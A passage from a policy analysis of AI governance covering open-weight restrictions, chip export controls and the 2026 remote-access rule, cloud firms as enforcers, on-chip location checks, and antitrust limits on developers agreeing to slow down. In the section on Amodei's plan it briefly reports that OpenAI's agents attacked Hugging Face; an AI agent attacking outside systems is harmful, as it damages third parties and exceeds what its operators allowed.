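| Tests before release | Keeps a dangerous model from becoming permanent | Hazard, if open and closed models face the same limit on risk | Tests and a short delay | Public testers | Free screening first | Needs a deadline and a right to retest |
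| EU exemption | Reduces paperwork; keeps safety duties for the largest models | Compute and license | Low below 10²⁵ FLOP | European Commission | Exemption based on measured danger | Developers may contest the systemic-risk label |
| Liability | Gives developers a reason to be careful | Hazard | Low under negligence, ruinous under strict liability | Courts | Negligence with clear testing duties | Full court procedure |
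| Export controls on weights | Almost no route after publication | Often the country | Checking every user | Commerce Department | Controls on hosting services | Often little, as in June 2026 |
| Procurement bans | Protects government data; does not stop criminals | Usually the company or country | Loss of government customers | Legislators and agencies | A security standard open to all | Waivers and an end date |
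| Official warnings | Helps buyers avoid a known flaw | Hazard if about one tested model | None directly, but customers may leave | Testing agency or regulator | Publishing the full results | A right to reply and correction |

### Whether a restriction only moves the risk

The most common objection to restricting American open-weight models is that users will switch to Chinese ones. An article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open development probably wouldn't slow China and would spread Chinese models around the world. Most governments, universities and startups can't build a frontier model, so they will build on whichever open model is available. Hedlin adds that the Chinese models may have weaker safeguards, and that the United States would lose credibility in talks about joint standards if it had no open models of its own to apply them to.

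This objection is strong for most models and weak for a few. A restriction delays attackers only until somebody else publishes an equally capable model. Raschka puts Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind the frontier and Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind. If the US government had blocked Ergo, Amazon's customers would have lost an alternative, but attackers could have downloaded Kimi without any delay, at least for the abilities that Raschka's scores reflect. But if an American company published the weights of today's best closed model, attackers would get its abilities roughly three months before a Chinese open model caught up, and perhaps four to seven months before in the case of hacking.

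A delay of a few months can be valuable if defenders use it. Suppose a new closed model finds a flaw in the computers of 1,000 hospitals, and half of the remaining hospitals fix it every three months. If an open model can exploit the flaw after five months, 315 hospitals are still exposed. Delaying that by three months would halve the number to 157. AISI similarly argues that the existing gap between open and closed models gives defenders with access to the best closed models time to prepare. If the hospitals don't have that access, or nobody installs the fixes, the delay achieves almost nothing.

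A delay of a few months matters much less for biology. If a vaccine program takes three years, five or eight months' warning makes little difference. The case for restricting a model that could help start an epidemic therefore has to rest on keeping that ability out of open models for years, which would require the main Chinese developers to cooperate.

Chinese cooperation may be possible. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping called in a July speech for both encouraging open source and ensuring that AI is secure and controllable. Webster thinks China hasn't yet decided how to balance the two. Z.ai's decision to withhold GLM-5.3's weights suggests that at least one Chinese developer takes the danger seriously. Amodei also thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible, because an epidemic would hurt China too.

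Hedlin's main proposal is to outcompete the dangerous models. The government would promise to pay American developers for open-weight models that meet set standards of performance and safety, with payment only on delivery. Hedlin thinks this would cost tens of billions of dollars. The plan would add competitors instead of removing them, and it could make safer models the ones most people build on, but it wouldn't stop a terrorist from choosing a more dangerous one.

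Astral Codex Ten prefers to wait before seeking restrictions on open-weight models. It argues that governments react strongly once a disaster begins, so the first serious AI-assisted attacks will bring restrictions long before society collapses, and that fighting a popular technology beforehand would waste political support. This is fairly convincing for hacking, since attacks are frequent and most of the damage is repairable. The blog concedes that biological attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no small attack to serve as a warning before a large one. A ban after the first attack would also stop only later models, while the attacker's model would remain on every computer that had already downloaded it.

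## Control over computing power

Restrictions on published weights mostly fail once copies exist, so many governments try to control the chips instead. Unlike a file of weights, which anyone can copy for almost nothing, a chip can be in only one data center at a time, and training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print their finest features. A government with influence over these three firms can affect AI development almost everywhere. But because the chips come from so few firms, chip suppliers and cloud companies can also decide who can train a frontier model, even where no law requires them to.

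### What a training run costs and who has the chips

The rental cost of a training run is roughly

cost = C ÷ (3,600 × R) × P

where C is training compute, R is the number of operations a chip completes each second and P is the price of renting it for an hour. Nvidia's H100 has a top speed of about 989 trillion operations a second and might average 40% of that during training. At $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, California's threshold, takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. Finishing in 90 days takes about 32,000 chips on one fast network.

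By July 2026, the most expensive training run had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses Epoch AI's data. Developers also spend heavily on experiments before the final run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training of models it released. A newcomer that learns from others' results can skip some of those experiments, so its costs would probably fall between those two figures.

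Five companies own most of the world's AI computing power. Google, the largest, has about a quarter of all the AI compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, and about three-quarters of Google's share runs on chips it designed itself. The other four depend mainly on Nvidia, which received about half of its data center revenue between 2024 and 2026 from its four or five largest customers, as Epoch AI notes. Chinese companies own just over 5% of the total, and their share has been falling.

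Leading developers use only part of this capacity. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. A newcomer can therefore find chips to rent, but very few sellers can offer 32,000 of them in one place for three months.

### Export controls on chips

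Since October 2022, companies have needed a US license to export advanced AI chips to China. In January 2026 the Commerce Department relaxed its licensing policy for chips such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. It now reviews each application individually instead of presuming it will refuse, according to its Bureau of Industry and Security. Among other conditions, a company's sales to China can't exceed 50% of the volume it supplies to US customers (Federal Register, 2026). Chinese buyers must also check their own customers to prevent banned parties from using the chips remotely, according to Morgan Lewis (2026).

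Chinese developers bear much of the burden, because they pay more for chips or use weaker ones. Nvidia and AMD lose sales, while Huawei gains Chinese customers who would otherwise have bought American chips.

There is good evidence that smugglers get around the controls. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. At 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its cooling, that would be about a million H100s, thirty times as many as the training run above needs.

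Nanos and colleagues work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry, and much of their evidence is private. Their public evidence comes from trade records. China reports importing 75 times more servers by value from Taiwan than Taiwan reports shipping to China. Part of the gap arises because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it goes first. Some of the servers are ordinary ones that need no license. But servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary machines.

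Quartz (2026) reports that Chinese AI companies may have used a legal gap to obtain Nvidia's Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. The gap appeared after the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era system of worldwide chip licenses. In May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that a company with a Chinese parent needs a license wherever it operates.

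The controls still seem to restrict supply. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had surged to $2.8 million. Buyers wouldn't pay so much if they could easily get the chips legally. But Chinese open-weight models remain only months behind the best closed ones, so the controls have at most slowed their developers. The controls also do nothing about dangerous abilities that appear first in American models.

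The Diffusion Rule would have gone much further. Hughes Hubbard & Reed compares it to wartime rationing, with almost unrestricted access for close US allies such as France, none for arms-embargoed countries, and national caps for dozens of countries in between, including India, Israel and Poland. Whether a developer faced a cap would have depended on its country, not on how careful it was. Companies in the middle group could have avoided the caps by getting a special certification, but this would have been much easier for a large cloud company than for a startup. The government formally repealed the rule in November 2026.

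### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until November, a Chinese company that couldn't import a chip could rent the same chip abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud wasn't an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

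The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data center that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. Data centers that already serve such companies have 90 days to obtain a license or face future export restrictions. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt.

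Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100's TPP is about 989 × 16, or 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. A conversion in Perkins Coie's summary of the Diffusion Rule gives the same answer. With 760 chips, the training run above would take more than ten years.

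The threshold therefore exempts small customers, and a company can't avoid it by splitting its work among data centers that operate as one network. But the rule also covers computing power used to run models, and an ordinary business with millions of users may need more than 760 chips.

The second part of the rule affects many companies with no Chinese customers. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States, in which case they only have to file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). A Singaporean cloud company that serves only local hospitals must therefore wait for a license, while Microsoft's data center nearby need not. The US could extend the exemption to any company that accepts the same inspections as American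 companies, although American parent companies may be easier for US officials to inspect and punish.

A less obvious part of the rule could protect Nvidia. Chip factories must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data center chips unless they have evidence otherwise. The rule now accepts fewer kinds of evidence for chip designers in countries that need a license. This makes it harder for China to have chips made through a front company, but it also makes it harder for a legitimate Singaporean startup to enter Nvidia's market.

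Cloud companies and their suppliers have borne the first costs. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule. Nanos and colleagues add that data center operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and that banks have paused loans for related projects. Some of the delayed business may return once companies get licenses.

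It is too early to know whether the rule slows Chinese developers. SemiAnalysis expects them to move training to China and keep running models abroad. Chinese companies may still build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. This is a large gap in the rule, although US officials can at least see what those data centers contain.

The rule's official aim is to stop foreign adversaries from using American computing power for weapons, espionage and cyberattacks. That is a legitimate safety purpose, but the rule applies equally to careful and reckless Chinese developers. If it delays the next Kimi or DeepSeek model, American developers will also face somewhat less pressure to keep their prices down. A longer American lead may justify this loss of competition, but only if American developers or defenders use the extra time to reduce the danger.

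### Customer checks and reports of training runs

The November rule makes data centers, chip factories and exporters investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a broader rule requiring US cloud companies to verify the identity of all foreign customers and report any that trained a large model useful for cyberattacks. The department hadn't finished that rule when President Biden left office.

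Tracing the owners of a company that rents eight chips may cost nearly as much as tracing those of one that rents 8,000. Large cloud companies have staff for this, but small ones may turn away foreign startups instead. Governments could avoid most of that harm by requiring full checks only for customers who rent thousands of chips. Little evidence exists yet on how well such checks work. They are probably better at deterring companies that value their reputation than at deterring smugglers who are already willing to forge shipping papers.

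A duty to report large training runs excludes almost nobody. Biden's October 2023 order required US developers to tell the government about runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and about the security of the resulting weights. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, too soon to show whether the reports helped. The EU still requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the EU's threshold. A report can't stop a dangerous model by itself, but it lets officials prepare tests before training ends. Officials need to keep the reports secret, since a rival would learn a lot from the size and timing of a run.

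### The cloud company as enforcer

Checks like these give cloud companies a duty to question or refuse customers who may also be competitors. Google sells Gemini, owns part of Anthropic and rents computing power to it. Amazon also sells its own models and owns part of Anthropic, and Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI. A newcomer that wants to train a frontier model may first have to describe its plans to one of these companies.

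A cloud company profits from refusing a newcomer if

q × s × L > m

where q is the chance that a refusal keeps the newcomer out of the market, s is the share the cloud company owns of an established developer, L is the profit that developer would lose to the newcomer and m is the profit from renting out the chips. Suppose s is 15%, L is $2 billion and m is $100 million. If no other cloud has enough chips, q is close to 100%, and refusing saves the cloud company $300 million on its stake at a cost of $100 million. If other clouds do have room and q is only 20%, refusing saves $60 million, and the cloud company is better off taking the customer.

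So competition among cloud companies helps protect newcomers, and Google's willingness to supply Anthropic suggests that it sometimes works. A safety rule that required all cloud companies to honor one another's refusals would weaken this protection. It would raise q to nearly 100%, and a single biased decision could shut a newcomer out everywhere.

Competition authorities have found reasons for concern but have blocked none of the main partnerships. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The three cloud companies had gained rights such as a share of revenue, some say in decisions and access to sensitive technical and business information. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on their partners' clouds. The staff warned that such deals could make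 it harder for developers to switch clouds and for other startups to get computing power, but didn't conclude that any of the partnerships was illegal.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided in 2024 and 2025 that it couldn't review the same three partnerships under its merger rules. It concluded that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it. Those decisions were about the CMA's powers, so they don't show that the partnerships are harmless. In July 2025, the CMA found in a separate inquiry into cloud services that competition wasn't working well, with fewer than 1% of British customers switching provider each year.

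Nvidia has also become an enforcer. In early November, before the US rule came out, it told its cloud partners abroad to get at least 51% of their revenue from outside China, according to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026). One provider said this would definitely hurt business. The quota is a poor measure of danger because it limits the share of revenue that comes from China rather than the amount. A cloud company with $10 billion in revenue could earn $4.9 billion of it from Chinese customers, while one with $100 million in revenue would break the limit by earning $60 million from them. Nvidia has good reason to fear punishment if its chips are diverted, but a cloud company it cuts off can't appeal to a court or regulator as it could against a license refusal.

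Cloud companies have to gather some of the facts, because nobody else can see who is using their machines, but a public agency could make the final decision. The cloud company would send its findings to the agency, which would decide by a fixed deadline and give written reasons. The law could also forbid the company from sharing a customer's plans with the people who build or invest in its own models.

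### Checks built into chips

Chips could do some of the checking themselves. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to make sure that advanced chips can verify their location. One method uses the time a signal takes to travel. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. If the reply arrives after t seconds, and signals in optical fiber travel at v kilometers a second, the chip can be no farther away than

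d = v × t ÷ 2

Signals travel at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is within 1,000 kilometers of the server. A server in Singapore could therefore confirm that a chip is still in southern Malaysia and not in China, which is more than twice as far away. The check is cheap and reveals nothing about the owner's work, but it wouldn't detect a Chinese company renting the Malaysian chip or cover the many chips already sold without a suitable key.

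Gomes favors stronger versions, in which a chip proves what kind of work it is doing and limits large unapproved jobs. He argues that restricting models without such controls drives people to unsupervised providers, whereas controls on chips would let developers publish weights more safely. His argument is plausible for large training runs but much less so for misuse of small models, which can run on a laptop. He accepts that no single layer of control deals with every threat.

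No country has tried these limits on a large scale, so the evidence that they would slow dangerous development is still theoretical. They could also give enormous power to whoever approves the jobs. If Nvidia or one government held the keys, it could stop a competitor's training run remotely, and a hacker who stole them might do the same. Nvidia argued in 2025 against building "kill switches" into chips for this reason, though it also has a commercial interest in selling chips without them. Gomes suggests an international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. That would be fairer than private control, but countries would need years to set it up, while location checks can start sooner and carry far less risk.

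### Public computing and equal access

Governments can also widen access by paying for computing power. In 2023 a US task force proposed a National AI Research Resource costing $2.6 billion over six years, and a small pilot began the next year. New York's Empire AI, a group of universities that share a computing center, started in 2024 with about $400 million in public and private money. California's SB 53 set up a group to plan a public cloud called CalCompute, but building it depends on future state budgets.

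These amounts are small next to private spending. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $109 million a day, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At that rate, it would match Empire AI's starting budget in four days and the whole six-year US proposal in 24.

Europe's plans are closer to frontier scale. Germany's JUPITER supercomputer has about 24,000 advanced Nvidia chips. Even if they were only as fast as H100s, JUPITER could complete the 10²⁶ FLOP run in about four months, but its many other users would have to stop work. In 2025 the European Commission announced plans for up to five AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each, and one of these could complete the same run in a month. The Commission aimed to raise €20 billion for them, which is as much as Anthropic alone now spends in a little over half a year.

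Public programs on this scale can help universities study safety and let smaller developers train specialized models, but they won't create a rival to Google. A public computing center can also require good security and safety tests in return for cheap access to its chips, so the same program can reduce danger and add competitors.

A duty of equal access would cost the public much less. Vipra and Korinek suggest regulating the leading model developers somewhat like public utilities, with equal access rights for their customers. The same duty would suit cloud companies with stakes in AI developers. They would have to offer similar customers similar prices and waiting times, and apply the same safety checks to their partners as to everyone else. The duty would be hard to enforce during a shortage, because a cloud company could say that its chips are already taken. Regulators could respond by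 requiring companies to record requests and refusals. The EU's Data Act addresses a related problem. From January 2027, it bans fees for switching cloud providers.

### How the controls do on the tests

| Instrument | Harm and route | Hazard or identity | Cost to a newcomer | Who decides | Less excluding option | Appeal and review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Slow military and other dangerous uses by hostile states | Nationality of the buyer and its parent | Very high for Chinese developers, low for others | Commerce Department | Licenses for harmless uses | License applications, case by case |
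| November 2026 rule | Closes the rental route around chip controls | Nationality, above a size threshold | High for clouds in five more countries | Commerce, directed by the Treasury and National Security Council | The US firms' exemption for any company that accepts inspection | Public comments until January 19, 2027 |
| Nvidia's 51% quota | Fewer rentals to Chinese companies | Nationality of customers | High for small clouds in Asia | Nvidia | A limit on the amount of computing power | No public procedure |
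| Cloud customer checks | Find hidden or dangerous customers | Hazard, if the checks depend on size and use | Delay, and disclosure of plans to a possible rival | The cloud company | Decisions by a public agency | Needs reasons and a deadline |
| Reports of training runs | Give officials time to test | Compute | Very low | The developer reports and officials respond | None obvious | Regular review of the threshold |
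| Location checks | Detect smuggled chips | Location | Low | Whoever runs the servers | None obvious | Needs a way to correct errors |

The 12 million TPP threshold in the November rule will also need regular review, because ordinary businesses keep using more computing power. If a Chinese retailer rents the equivalent of 200 H100s abroad for customer service today and doubles that every year, it will cross the threshold in about two years without training any model.

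## Safety agreements and standards written by competing developers

A developer that slows down to make its models safer may lose customers to one that doesn't, so several of the largest developers want permission to coordinate. Competition law normally forbids rivals from agreeing on how much they produce, because they can profit from such an agreement whether or not it protects anyone. The US Supreme Court has ruled several times on safety rules written by competitors, and its rulings leave AI developers much more room to write joint standards than to agree to slow down.

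### Why rivals might need to agree

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, asked AI labs to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its open letter, but no lab paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, attributes this to mistrust, since no lab could be confident the others would follow. A developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals may conclude that stopping would make the world less safe.

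Suppose two developers, each worth $200 billion, lead a market, and a serious AI disaster would bankrupt both. The chance of a disaster falls by 0.5 percentage points if one slows down for a year and by 2 points if both do. The table shows what each developer gains or loses.

| | It slows down alone | Both slow down |
|---|---|---|
| Lost sales | −$6 billion | −$1 billion |
| Savings on training | +$2 billion | +$2 billion |
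| Lower risk of bankruptcy | +$1 billion | +$4 billion |
| Total | −$3 billion | +$5 billion |
| Total if AI poses no danger | −$4 billion | +$1 billion |

Neither developer will slow down alone, although each would gain $5 billion if both did. The public might gain far more.

The last row shows why competition authorities are suspicious. Even with no danger, each developer gains $1 billion from the agreement, because it can spend less on training without losing customers to the other. Their customers pay the same prices for models that improve more slowly. The developers' wish to agree is therefore poor evidence that the danger is real.

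### When an agreement is a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they usually treat cartel agreements, in which competitors agree to fix prices or limit output, as illegal per se, meaning that no justification is considered. A joint pause is an agreement among developers to stop developing and releasing products, so a court could easily treat it as illegal per se.

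The legal risk of a safety agreement depends on its design. Felstead discusses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer pauses work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers then pause work on similar models until someone has fixed the problem. If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If each signs a contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the scheme is easier to defend than a direct agreement, but one company's failed test still reduces another's output. A formal pact among the developers carries the most risk. The features that make a pact work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, also make it easy to prove in court.

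State attorneys general can sue the developers even if federal officials decide not to, and customers can sue for three times their losses. If an unlawful slowdown cost subscribers $500 million, the developers could owe $1.5 billion. A cautious company lawyer might therefore veto an agreement that a court would eventually have allowed.

Competition from developers outside a pact limits what its members can gain by acting as a cartel. If the leaders halved their pace and other developers kept theirs, the best open-weight models, now about four months behind, would catch up in about eight months, or somewhat later if their developers rely on distillation from the leaders' models. After that, a pact among the leaders alone would protect neither their profits nor the public. The pact would threaten competition much more if the leaders could also impose their terms on outsiders, for example through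 a standard that every large customer requires.

### Amodei's plan and the request for a waiver

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued on September 12 that developers must improve their models more slowly. Amodei had become more worried because AI was helping to build its own successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei asks companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have, but doesn't ask anyone to halt training. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that an extra year or two would now greatly reduce the risk.

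The plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei acknowledges that some of the coordination in the second step is legally difficult and needs government support. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) describes the request as a narrow waiver that would let competitors discuss safety without the discussions themselves becoming a legal problem. Governments would have to permit the talks but not take part in them. If the waiver covered only talks, the developers could still be sued over whatever they agreed, but extending it to limits on progress would exempt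 them from one of the central rules of competition law.

An American waiver also wouldn't help in Europe. The European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and Constantin notes that the only informal safe harbor it offers for standards written by competitors covers sustainability standards.

OpenAI's Altman agreed within a day that developers need to pace the frontier. He promised to admit embedded evaluators too, and said OpenAI wouldn't wait for a waiver. Four consumers soon sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need a waiver. The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement, because companies may legally copy one another's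 decisions. Altman's quick public endorsement makes an agreement easier to argue than if OpenAI had silently adopted the same policy.

A more modest exemption was already before Congress. In July 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill that Mills describes as a narrow exemption for AI labs that share information about threats. For example, a developer that caught criminals using its model to write malicious software could warn its rivals what to look for. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill. Neither Mills's description of the Banks-Schiff bill nor the example involves slowing AI development, so support for that bill doesn't imply support for a waiver that would let developers coordinate their pace.

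### The objections

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, replied to Amodei's essay a day later. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to letting a few dominant companies both write them and decide how fast the technology advances. He calls this "a cartel by any other name" and offers two precedents.

The first is credit ratings. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, needed reliable bond ratings for its rules on how much capital brokers must hold. It gave official status to three rating agencies, which were paid by the issuers whose bonds they rated. As Gomez points out, the SEC never published criteria for how other agencies could qualify. Gomez leaves out that it later recognized several more, but mergers had brought the number back to three by 2000. Those three went on to give top ratings to bonds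 backed by risky mortgages. Congress required a formal application process in 2006, but the same three agencies still dominate the market. It is therefore much easier to keep a market open from the start than to reopen it later.

Gomez's other example is the 1985 European exemption for car distribution. Manufacturers argued that they needed to control who sold and serviced their cars because cars were complex and safety-critical. This control became a problem for independent garages, and in 2002 the European Commission replaced the rules with stricter ones that gave garages better access to technical information. The case shows how a believable safety argument can protect a profitable business. But it concerned contracts between manufacturers and their dealers, so it offers little evidence about whether rival manufacturers should be able to agree on a pace of development.

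Cohere competes with the companies it criticizes, so Gomez also has a commercial motive. His argument about published criteria is still sound, and it applies to any official list of approved AI evaluators.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere but thinks good intentions won't survive Anthropic's commercial ambitions. He notes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the company's stock market debut. Karpf mainly criticizes the embedded evaluators. The law requires banks to have government supervisors on site, backed by the threat of heavy fines, but evaluators invited by a developer have no such backing. Karpf argues that the evaluators aren't independent if the AI companies' backers pay them as well as Anthropic's own staff, and that if they earn a fifth as much, they will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. He compares them to Arthur Andersen,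 the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

Anthropic has given its evaluators the right to publish their findings, a real safeguard that Arthur Andersen's arrangement lacked. But that right may not be enough if Anthropic can also end its arrangement with them. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), who says the agency could do much more to hold AI companies responsible for harm. Stronger enforcement would give each developer its own reason to slow down, without an agreement among rivals.

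Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, but they also propose a way to structure safety talks. The Trump administration was equally critical, as Law360 reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In investing, a moat is whatever protects a company from competitors. Law360 describes the exemption that companies sought from Congress and regulators as broad, while Amodei had described his waiver as narrow. This difference in scope matters more than the labels, and only a written proposal with defined limits could settle it.

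In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its panel of antitrust experts from across the political spectrum how the law should treat an agreement to slow or coordinate new AI capabilities. Almost none wanted Congress to write an antitrust exemption. The most common answer was that existing law can handle legitimate cooperation but that guidance from the agencies would help. One expert warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another argued that developers have shown they lack the incentive to be careful, so the government should regulate AI directly. The Chamber is a business lobby and chose the panel itself, but such a panel might have been expected to favor an exemption for business, which makes the result more convincing.

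### Four cases on safety and competition

*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is the hardest precedent for a joint slowdown to overcome. The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would encourage cheap and dangerous designs. The Supreme Court rejected this defense without deciding whether the danger was real. It held that Congress chose competition when it passed the Sherman Act, so defendants can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition is harmful.

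AI developers who agreed to delay their models would have to make nearly the same argument. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient because an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought anything from the developers. Ordinary engineering work does differ, since the client has some reason to care about quality. But people who use a bridge don't choose its engineer either, and the Court still ruled against the society.

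Competitors have much more freedom to write technical standards, but *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) shows how they can abuse it. The society writes a boiler safety code that most US states had adopted. McDonnell & Miller had long dominated the market for devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. In 1971 a newcomer, Hydrolevel, won an important customer with a different design.

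A McDonnell & Miller vice president was also vice chairman of the society's committee on that part of the code. He helped draft a question to the society about whether a time delay like Hydrolevel's was acceptable. The committee's chairman wrote a reply suggesting it wasn't, which McDonnell & Miller's salespeople used to tell customers that Hydrolevel's device broke the code. The Supreme Court held the society liable because its volunteers had acted with its apparent authority, even though the society hadn't approved the scheme or gained from it. An AI standards body would run the same risk if it let one developer's employees decide whether a rival's model complied.

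*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned the National Electrical Code, which a private association writes and many states routinely make law. The code approved steel pipes for electrical wiring, and a manufacturer of plastic pipes wanted approval too. Steel companies said that plastic pipes would give off toxic fumes in a fire. They also recruited 230 people to join the association, paid their expenses and told them how to vote. The association rejected plastic pipes by 394 votes to 390.

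The Supreme Court refused the steel companies immunity from antitrust law even though they hadn't broken the association's rules. It accepted that private safety standards can benefit competition if the process keeps companies with a financial interest from biasing the result. The fumes may well have been a hazard worth testing the pipes for, but that didn't entitle the steel companies to buy the vote.

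Official status doesn't necessarily protect a standards body from antitrust liability either. Six of the eight members of North Carolina's dental board were practicing dentists. After dentists complained about cheaper competitors who whitened teeth, the board sent at least 47 letters ordering non-dentists to stop. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a board controlled by active members of the profession it regulates is immune only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of the board's decisions, have the power to veto or change them, and not be a competitor itself.

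This ruling is about state boards, but it is a good model for a federal exemption. Having an official sit in on developers' meetings wouldn't meet its standard, but requiring an agency to approve each agreement probably would.

### What developers may ask the government to do

Competitors can legally lobby together for laws that hurt their rivals. The leading case, *Noerr* (1961), involved railroads that campaigned against truckers, partly to stop Pennsylvania from allowing heavier trucks. The Supreme Court held that petitioning the government doesn't violate the Sherman Act, even if the goal is to destroy competition. The main exception is sham petitioning, such as filing a baseless lawsuit only to burden a competitor.

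Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can therefore legally ask Congress for an antitrust waiver, a limit on the pace of AI development or a ban on open-weight models. If Congress agrees, rivals can't sue the companies for harm the law causes. But the immunity doesn't cover a private agreement to slow down while the companies wait for a law. It also didn't protect the steel companies in *Allied Tube*, because the plastic pipe manufacturer sought damages for sales it lost when buyers followed the private code, not for harm from the laws based on it.

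Informal approval from officials doesn't give competitors immunity from antitrust law. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had propped up gasoline prices. The companies argued that government officials knew about the scheme, but the Court said that officials' tacit approval gave no immunity because Congress hadn't authorized it. The case is relevant because the White House reportedly told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to reach a consensus on standards among themselves before the government did more.

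### The designs on offer

Of the safety agreements competing developers might make, sharing information about threats restricts competition least. The Justice Department and the FTC said in 2014 that properly designed sharing about cyberattacks was unlikely to raise antitrust problems, so an antitrust exemption may be unnecessary for much of this work. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, likewise argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. However, developers might share the names of suspicious customers and all refuse to serve them. A security researcher who had tested malicious software for good reasons could then lose access to every leading model. Developers could avoid most of this risk by sharing technical signs of an attack instead of names, and by letting each company decide for itself whom to serve.

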